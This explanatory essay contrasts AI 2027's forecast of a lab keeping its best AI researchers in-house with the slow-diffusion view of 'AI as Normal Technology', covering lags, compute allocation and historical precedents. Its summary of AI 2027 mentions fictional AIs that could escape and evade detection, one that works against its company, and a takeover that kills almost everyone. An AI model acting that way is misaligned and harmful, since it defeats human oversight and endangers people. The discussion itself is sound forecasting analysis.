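# Forecasts of AI Researchers Kept Inside One Lab Versus Forecasts of AI Spreading Slowly Through the Economy

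## What the two forecasts disagree about

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sell access to these models and also use them to build the next ones. Two works from April 2025 disagree sharply about who will have the use of AI if it becomes good enough to do AI research more or less by itself, and how soon the rest of the world will feel the effect.

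In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean tell a story about the next few years, with dates for its events. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Alexander is a blogger. The five predict that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In their story, one American lab keeps its best automated researchers for itself and gets far ahead of everyone else. An automated researcher is an AI agent (a model with tools and a goal to pursue) that does the work of a research scientist or engineer with little human help.

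Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy and society over decades, and they regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

### How AI could come to build AI

To make a frontier model, a lab first collects and cleans an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, processing billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections (its weights) to correct its mistakes. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and takes a lot of human labour.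 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A lab needs computing power (usually called "compute"), data, algorithms, and people who work out what to try next. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a lab needs. If a researcher finds a training method that gets the same result from half the computation, the lab's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. This is why forecasters care about speeding up research, as opposed to just buying more hardware. They use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

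*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) splits the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing the next idea). Agents now do much of the engineering. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Agents also run experiments that a person has specified. Anthropic says that in mid-2026 people still largely chose which problems were worth working on, and it has little reason to understate what Claude can do, since it sells Claude.

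If agents took over the choosing as well, AI systems would be designing and building their own more capable successors, with each round speeding up the next. This is called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces. He argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

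I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once AI could improve AI, but his passage doesn't give the speed of improvement, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24, so on paper any number of rounds fits into two years. If each round instead takes a fifth longer than the last, because the easy ideas have been used up, AI still improves AI but there is no explosion.

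In the two teams' later joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect rapid gains once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something outside the lab, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold the process up. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio argues that recent training methods have improved models most on work that a computer can mark right or wrong, such as code and mathematics. This does not show that the models have gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

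### Inside the lab

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future AI systems will be used first inside the companies developing them. This is usually called internal deployment, though definitions vary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier writers used the term only for models that nobody but the developer can use. Its own definition covers any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model.

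The broader definition of internal deployment is better for thinking about research. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. That help was just as useful to OpenAI whether or not outsiders could buy Codex, yet under the narrower definition it would stop counting as internal deployment on the day of release.

A lab hoards when it keeps its best research agents for internal use while outsiders get weaker models or none. The word need not imply blame, since a lab might hold a model back because the model is dangerous or because the lab needs the chips for its own experiments. A short delay before release is unremarkable, so what matters is how long outsiders wait and which models they are waiting for. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's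 GPT-5.5 as models that their makers appear to have used internally before release. It also allows for the possibility that some models are never released.

### Three lags

Three separate delays stand between a new capability in a lab and a changed world outside.

The release lag is the time between when a lab first uses a model internally and when outsiders can use that model or an equivalent one.

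The catch-up lag is the time rivals need to match the leader. A rival may be another lab or the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For the restaurant, the lag is how long the place across the road takes to work out the recipe.

The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and people using it widely and productively. For example, a clinic can get fast broadband and keep faxing its referrals for years.

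The effect of a lab's decision to withhold a model depends on how quickly rivals catch up and how long adoption takes. Suppose the leading lab plans to withhold a model for twelve months, but a rival matches it after five and starts selling its own version a month later. Outsiders then wait only six months, so fast rivals limit the release lag, provided that they sell what they build. The full wait for wider effects is the release lag plus the adoption lag. If adoption takes twenty years, a six-month release lag adds little to the wait, but if adoption takes six months, the release lag is half of it.

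A forecaster can expect one lag to be long and another short. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, holds that the public is already months behind what labs have internally, and that once AI automates AI research, a lag of a few months will amount to a huge gap in capability, even if the lag itself doesn't grow. If AI improved ten times as fast as it would without AI's help (a research speed-up of ten), a six-month lag would hide what used to be five years of progress. Rivals in *AI 2027* start only three to nine months behind.

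Yet the same team expects a short adoption lag. It thinks superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would be so useful that people would deploy it widely. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes, among other theses, that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, or spread into actual use by people, firms and institutions.

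Narayanan and Kapoor expect the long delay to come later, in adoption. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in most industries but takes time and reorganisation to produce benefits. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products. If adoption takes decades, a few months of secrecy in a lab will hardly affect the economy.

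Anthropic raises a third possibility, which is not the main forecast of either work, that research inside a lab could run as fast as the computers allow while most people's lives change slowly. Extra intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Fast research and slow adoption are compatible, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

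The two teams also agree more about the near future than their titles suggest. In the joint essay, they agree that AI will be a normal technology, spreading gradually, until strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do at a computer, equally well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. They disagree about whether a lab can build it soon by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Several years of ordinary-looking progress could therefore fit either view.

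### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A scenario describes one way events could unfold. A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome, such as a 50% chance of strong AGI by a certain year, and people can check a series of these forecasts against what happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both capability forecasts and four scenarios ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress.

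Some scenarios make no prediction. The UK Government Office for Science describes the futures in its *AI Scenarios 2030* as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy, and says they are "not predictions". The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation for what governments should do.

*AI 2027* is an awkward in-between case. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also call their story one of many possible futures, and they published separate numerical forecasts alongside it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explained that every added detail makes a story more useful to argue with but less likely to come true. For example, the team had to give its fictional AI a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the ones they chose.

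Picking the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem either, because the resulting story is too tame. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month of something really strange happening. In any single month, most likely nothing strange happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely event will produce two years without a strange one. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one strange event in those two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

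In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 explaining that the year in the title had been their mode for AGI, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the thing has happened. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

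Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and 2028 at publication, when Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time that the team kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and moving the story would have been annoying. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians or model outputs, which exaggerated how much the team had changed its mind. The team objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, adding that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

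Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview, and their essay does not tell a dated story. They say they aim to describe the "median outcome" and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so the essay is harder to score than a list of percentages would be. They did try to include predictions that could reveal whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

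## AI 2027: a lab that keeps its best AI researchers

The lab in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional company that Kokotajlo and colleagues invented to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain has a lead of three to nine months, and it concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research because it wants to stay ahead of both its American competitors and China. Its models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and most of the plot takes place between mid-2025 and the end of 2027. In a forerunner, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), automated researchers also carry AI quickly past human level.

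### From Agent-0 to Agent-5

In late 2025, OpenBrain's customers have Agent-0, which took 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, about fifty times as many as GPT-4. OpenBrain already has a better model in-house, Agent-1, which is unusually good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several competitors have matched Agent-0. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems extremely fast, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has never played.

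With Agent-1's help, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ratio, here 1.5, the "AI R&D progress multiplier". It accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only algorithms, which they credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, and research agents don't speed up the supply of chips. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast.

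Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. Its "research taste", or judgment about what to study next and which experiments to run, is weaker, at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Every human researcher now manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2.

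Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help find two big algorithmic improvements. One lets a model reason in its own internal numbers without writing its thoughts out as text. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that used to take it a lot of thinking. They lead to Agent-3 in March 2027, which codes better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirty times, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because the company can't run experiments as fast as Agent-3 can write them. By June it is 10, so OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month.

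Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed. The public first hears of it in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo containing evidence that Agent-4 has been working against the company. A committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story splits at this decision.

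In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own interests, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, but the new model's multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. A very small committee of humans stays in charge.

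The table follows the race ending. The training dates come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), one of several supplements to the scenario. OpenBrain keeps updating its models, so it can start using a model before training ends.

| Model | Training | Use inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | In use by late 2025 | None given | Public by late 2025 |
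| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | From late 2025 | 1.5, later 2 | Early 2026, after a few months; cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | From Jan 2027; thousands of copies | 3 | None; rivals' models come close in July 2027, after six months |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | From Mar 2027; 200,000 copies or more | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August | Only Agent-3-mini, in July 2027, after four months |
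| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | From Sept 2027; 300,000 copies | 50 | None |
| Agent-5 | No dates given | From Nov 2027; 400,000 copies | 250, then 2,000 | Top officials in Dec 2027; everyone by mid-2028, after about seven months |

The waits in the last column are not very long, but the lab makes a lot of progress during them. If the multiplier is 3 in January and February 2027, 4 from March to May and 10 in June, then in the six months that outsiders go without anything like Agent-2, the lab makes algorithmic progress that would have taken 28 months at the old human pace.

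### Why OpenBrain holds models back

OpenBrain's official reason for withholding Agent-2 is safety. Its tests show that, if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Agent-2 is also only a little worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. These are good reasons, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing the decision, and add that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

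A footnote in AI 2027 gives a more mundane motive for not releasing Agent-2. The model is still improving quickly with further training, so the lab has no particular reason to turn it into a product yet. Labs often take a few months to release a model after getting a result anyway, partly for safety testing.

OpenBrain also needs its chips for internal research. When it releases a model in July 2027, it chooses Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but costs a tenth as much. It designs the model to use few chips so that serving customers won't slow that research. It also has a competitive reason to release the model that month, since the trailing American labs have just released models approaching Agent-2.

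Secrecy gets tighter as the models improve. At the start of 2027, about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. The British government's AI safety institute hasn't been told, even though OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment, because the agreement covered only external deployment and Agent-2 is used only inside the company.

The need for revenue, however, gives a lab a reason to release models. Dean projects that the leading company will spend about $100 billion on computing in 2027 and take in about $140 billion in revenue. A lab spending that much has to sell something good, unless investors or a government will cover all its costs. OpenBrain earns its revenue by selling the two mini models while keeping its best AI researchers for internal use.

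### A lead of months, and a theft

OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that is about six months behind in mid-2026. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power at that point. Its government concentrates more and more of that power at DeepCent and also decides to steal a model.

In February 2027, a month after Agent-2 goes to work, Chinese spies steal its weights. They use an OpenBrain insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the weights from each, all in less than two hours. The Chinese government gets Agent-2 about five months before OpenBrain's ordinary customers can use anything like it. Keeping a model off the market doesn't protect its weights from theft, and OpenBrain's security can stop criminals but not a determined state.

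The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, but in August 2027 DeepCent is still two months behind. It has half of OpenBrain's computing power and a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. At a multiplier of 25, two months of work produces as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in about four years. By November the gap has grown to three months.

AI 2027 assumes a single clear leader, which its team admits has held up poorly. On AXRP, Lifland said that they started writing in early 2024, when OpenAI was probably ahead, and carried that situation forward. The race had tightened by the time they published, but changing the number of leading companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and expects it would leave a smaller gap between the AI a lab has internally and what the public sees.

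OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 to itself for half a year because nobody else sells anything as good. If it had an equal competitor, it would lose customers every month it waited. Lifland thinks the leader could still pull away later. If progress becomes fast enough, a company two months ahead would have much better AIs. Each chip would then be worth far more to it than to its rivals, so it might buy theirs.

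### Who gets the chips

Dean projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. He expects each of the two or three leading companies to have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10%.

The way the leading company divides its computing power changes even more. Dean estimates that in 2024 customers use 33% of it, training runs 40%, and research experiments only 4%. For the last quarter of 2027, Dean forecasts 13% for customers, 20% for training runs, and 35% for experiments. Producing synthetic training data takes a little over 20%, which is most of the rest.

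OpenBrain's whole strategy is automated research, but running the automated researchers takes just 6% of its compute. It already has hundreds of thousands of them, more than it can keep busy. Running more would use up the chips they would need to test their ideas.

OpenBrain grows so much that the computing power serving its customers rises from the equivalent of 75,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in 2024) to about 2 million. The computing power for its experiments rises from the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s to more than 5 million. OpenBrain hoards in the sense that its own research gets the larger part of the growth.

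Dean describes the internal split as a best guess, not an informed forecast, and there is reason to doubt its starting point. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites an estimate that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. Dean's split starts with ten times as much for training runs as for experiments. The categories may not match exactly, but if the estimate is right, labs were already using a lot of computing power for experiments while they sold nearly everything they had, so a shift towards experiments would be a poor sign of hoarding.

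The growing concentration of computing power is also in doubt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that dedicated labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic used a small fraction of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with Google, Meta and everyone else. Lifland says OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it was the first to use large amounts of computing power. He thinks the AI 2027 team could have foreseen a close race instead of a single leader if it had guessed that chips would stay spread out.

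### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027, OpenBrain goes from Agent-3 to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) argues for this short time, assuming that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* dates that milestone by when the leading company develops the coder internally, so the takeoff period starts before outsiders have anything comparable.

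AI 2027's definitions are demanding. A lab has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent doing the coding work of AI research thirty times as fast as the lab's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the lab's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar margin over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

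For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need if they had no AI help and no additional chips. They then work out how much faster the step would go with AI doing research. These are their median estimates:

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | About 4 months |
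| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The first step would take humans four years, or a little under ten months at five times the speed. But the AIs improve along the way, raising the multiplier from 5 towards 25 and cutting the time to about four months. In the story, Agent-3 spends this period writing new training environments, including ones that teach research taste, the skill it lacks. Better taste then speeds up the next round of research.

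The work also gets harder at every step. The human-only time goes up about fivefold each time, from 4 to 19 to 95 years. The steps get shorter only if the multiplier grows faster than the work, and in the medians the two grow at fairly similar rates. The second step takes as long as the first, and only the third is clearly shorter. Growth models of automated research describe this same relationship with equations.

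The ranges around the medians are very wide. For the last step, the 80% interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the arrival of superintelligence, it runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The median arrival date is April 2028, a few months later than in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they rely heavily on intuition.

AI 2027 uses a multiplier of 25 for the gains from superhuman AI researchers, which its forecasters estimated in three ways. First, they listed all the ways such researchers could help and multiplied the gains together. This gave 417, which they dropped because it felt too high. The second method started from informal polls about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the computing power, and it gave 26. The third started from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier labs and gave 24.

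The agreement between the last two methods, which surprised the forecasters, is less surprising than it looks because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor comes from a survey of eight of their friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same survey also produces the jump from 25 to 250. The numbers could still be right, and it is hard to see who else could have answered the question in early 2025, but 250 is an extrapolation from a handful of opinions about human colleagues.

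A common objection to the forecast is based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only some of its parts speed up. According to this objection, if 10% of the work in AI research can't go any faster, AI research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that an AI with better research taste would choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so it would have to do the slow part fewer times.

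That reply is partly right, but it makes the argument depend more on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Their survey found that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about three times as fast as one staffed by median researchers, just by choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that there is at least a thousandfold more room for improvement above the best humans, though nobody has measured taste in that range.

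In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the critic was startled to learn that a superhuman AI researcher has to beat humans at basically everything except vision. The reply was that the milestone covers whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities. This broad definition makes a large multiplier easier to believe, because few slow human tasks remain to delay research, but it also makes it harder to believe that a lab will reach the milestone five months after the superhuman coder.

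The scenario doesn't follow mechanically from these calculations. Lifland said on AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones but mostly explained the team's reasoning. He also described a mistake in the separate model of when the superhuman coder arrives. That model assumed that software progress doubles if AI doubles researchers' speed, which ignores how later improvements are harder to find. The takeoff calculation avoids this error by comparing humans and AIs from the same starting point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced both models that December, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups before then.

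### What would happen without hoarding

If OpenBrain released every model on the day it began using it, much of the plot would stay the same. The self-improvement loop depends on OpenBrain using its own models, whether or not anyone else has them. The copies of Agent-3 would still write code and run experiments, and Agent-4 would still come out of training with the wrong goals. China would still have a reason to steal the weights, because customers who use a model over the internet don't receive them.

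The research might go somewhat slower. Customers would want the full Agent-3, at ten times the price of the small version, and serving them would require chips. If those chips came out of the 35% set aside for experiments, the multiplier would fall.

OpenBrain's lead depends in part on keeping Agent-3 from other companies. In August 2027, OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI computing power, and the other American companies together have about 50%. If those companies could use Agent-3 for their own research, most of America's automated research would happen outside OpenBrain. OpenBrain would still have an earlier start and a lot of chips in one place, but it could hardly get as far ahead as it does in the story.

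The scenario's politics also depend on OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself. In May 2027 most people underestimate how fast AI is moving, partly because so few have access to OpenBrain's newest models. The October leak is a shock for the same reason. If millions of people had been using Agent-4 for a month, its abilities would not have been news, and outsiders might have found the signs of sabotage themselves. But the job losses would also have come sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that keeping Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house gives the government some extra time.

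### Wide use inside the scenario

Although the lab in *AI 2027* keeps its best AI researchers to itself, many people outside it use AI. In 2025 consumer agents struggle to catch on, but many companies fit agents into their work. By late 2026, Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini are on sale and the American stock market has risen 30% in a year. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and ten thousand people march against AI in Washington.

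Agent-3-mini, released in July 2027, has much larger effects. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment rises by only one percentage point over the year because AI also creates some new jobs. In the race ending, Agent-5 becomes public in 2028 and runs special economic zones, where factories make a million new robots a month by the end of that year.

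In AI 2027, businesses adopt each new model within months of its going on sale, and the scenario covers only briefly the retraining and reorganisation that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. Government rules still cause some delay. In 2026, procurement rules slow the Department of Defense's integration of OpenBrain's models. In 2028, a superintelligence is inventing new medicines every week, but they still have to go through the Food and Drug Administration.

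## AI as Normal Technology: decades of gradual spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, rather than months as in *AI 2027*, and most of their argument is about what happens after a lab has a good model. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The prediction depends partly on whether people follow the prescription. For example, they expect hospitals to adopt AI slowly partly because hospitals ought to be careful, so the forecast would be less accurate if hospitals were careless.

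*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society, and that both benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a lab develops it. They expect these effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in the original essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. By the same reasoning, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their thesis.

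The view in "AI as Normal Technology" is therefore hard to test with news of better models, but it can be tested with data on adoption and evidence on whether AI can improve itself.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their framework from the theory of how innovations spread. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

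| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product improves people's work | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
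| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concern for safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and social norms |

A capable model can still make a bad product if it's unreliable. One successful run is enough for a demonstration, but customers need nearly every run to work. If an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

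A product can also reach hundreds of millions of people without changing what most of them do. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used one on a given day, even though the models were available.

The original essay makes a similar point with a survey from August 2024, which the technologist Steve Newman discusses in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a close reading of the essay. The survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more, so the range comes entirely from uncertainty about how many hours people use it.

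The same survey found that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than personal computers, which only 20% of adults had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on Substack, objects that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies use or build into their own software, and probably misses the heaviest individual users. Both objections are fair, but the first suggests that the survey overstates AI's spread and the second that it understates it.

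Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about why AI feels so fast. They had attributed the feeling to a bias that always makes the current upheaval seem the biggest, but they now see a real difference in how the technology reaches people. In the 1990s people waited years for computers and internet connections to get cheaper, and meanwhile gained some experience with them at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think habits and organisations still change slowly.

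### Caution in hospitals

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind the products. One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It is sensible for a hospital to wait for evidence from other hospitals before adopting such a tool.

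A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from leaving diagnoses to AI.

Some delays have no such justification. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show that institutions can keep using old technology when better technology exists.

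### Electricity and the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, and factories could buy electric motors in the same decade. Steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery in American manufacturing around 1900, according to Devine (1983). By 1920 electricity had overtaken steam. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station.

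Factory owners had reasons to electrify slowly. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft and belts, so the work changed little.

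Later, factories used one motor for each small group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in buildings designed for that purpose. Managers had to find the best arrangements by trial and error, and workers had to learn different jobs. The productivity gains depended on this reorganisation as well as on the motor.

An insurer that uses AI to draft its letters but still sends every claim past the same five desks is roughly where a factory was when it had installed an electric motor but kept the ceiling shaft that drove its machines. The letters get written faster, but a claim that waits two weeks at the fourth desk still takes about as long to settle.

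Steam engines took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine, according to an IMF article (2025). The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise the total much, and workers had to move into factories.

These precedents suggest that a general-purpose technology takes time to pay off, but they are a weaker guide to how long. There have been only a few such technologies, and an electrified factory needed new walls and floors, whereas a company can change its software without construction. AI could pay off sooner if construction took up much of electricity's forty years, but electricity is a better guide if most of that time was spent working out how to use the motors.

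AI might also belong to more than one category of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions by what happens to productivity growth after people adopt them. The light bulb boosted growth temporarily, until everyone had light bulbs. The dynamo, or electric generator, kept leading to new uses. The microscope improved research itself, so its benefits came through later discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is about the dynamo, while *AI 2027* depends on AI acting like the microscope and greatly improving AI research. Dynamos did not design better dynamos, so the forty years it took to rearrange factories are little evidence of how fast AI could improve AI.

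### Why a lab needs the outside world

Slow adoption alone would not stop a lab from building something far beyond human ability while its customers were still learning to use last year's model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also argue that capabilities themselves depend on use.

"AI as Normal Technology" compares two systems that learned from their own experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the software. Car companies couldn't learn from millions of failures, as AlphaZero could, because untested cars can hurt people.

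Suppose a company lets its self-driving cars drive ten times as many miles a year only after a year of safe driving at the current level. Going from a thousand miles a year to a billion takes six such increases, and so at least six years, even if its engineers can write each new version of the software overnight.

Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing. A lot of what people know at work never reached the internet. Companies keep some of it as trade secrets and can't share some for privacy reasons. Much of the rest is knowledge nobody writes down, such as which supplier always delivers late or which manager has to hear about a problem before the meeting.

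Some new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations. To learn whether a drug is safe or what an economic policy does, someone has to try it and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't.

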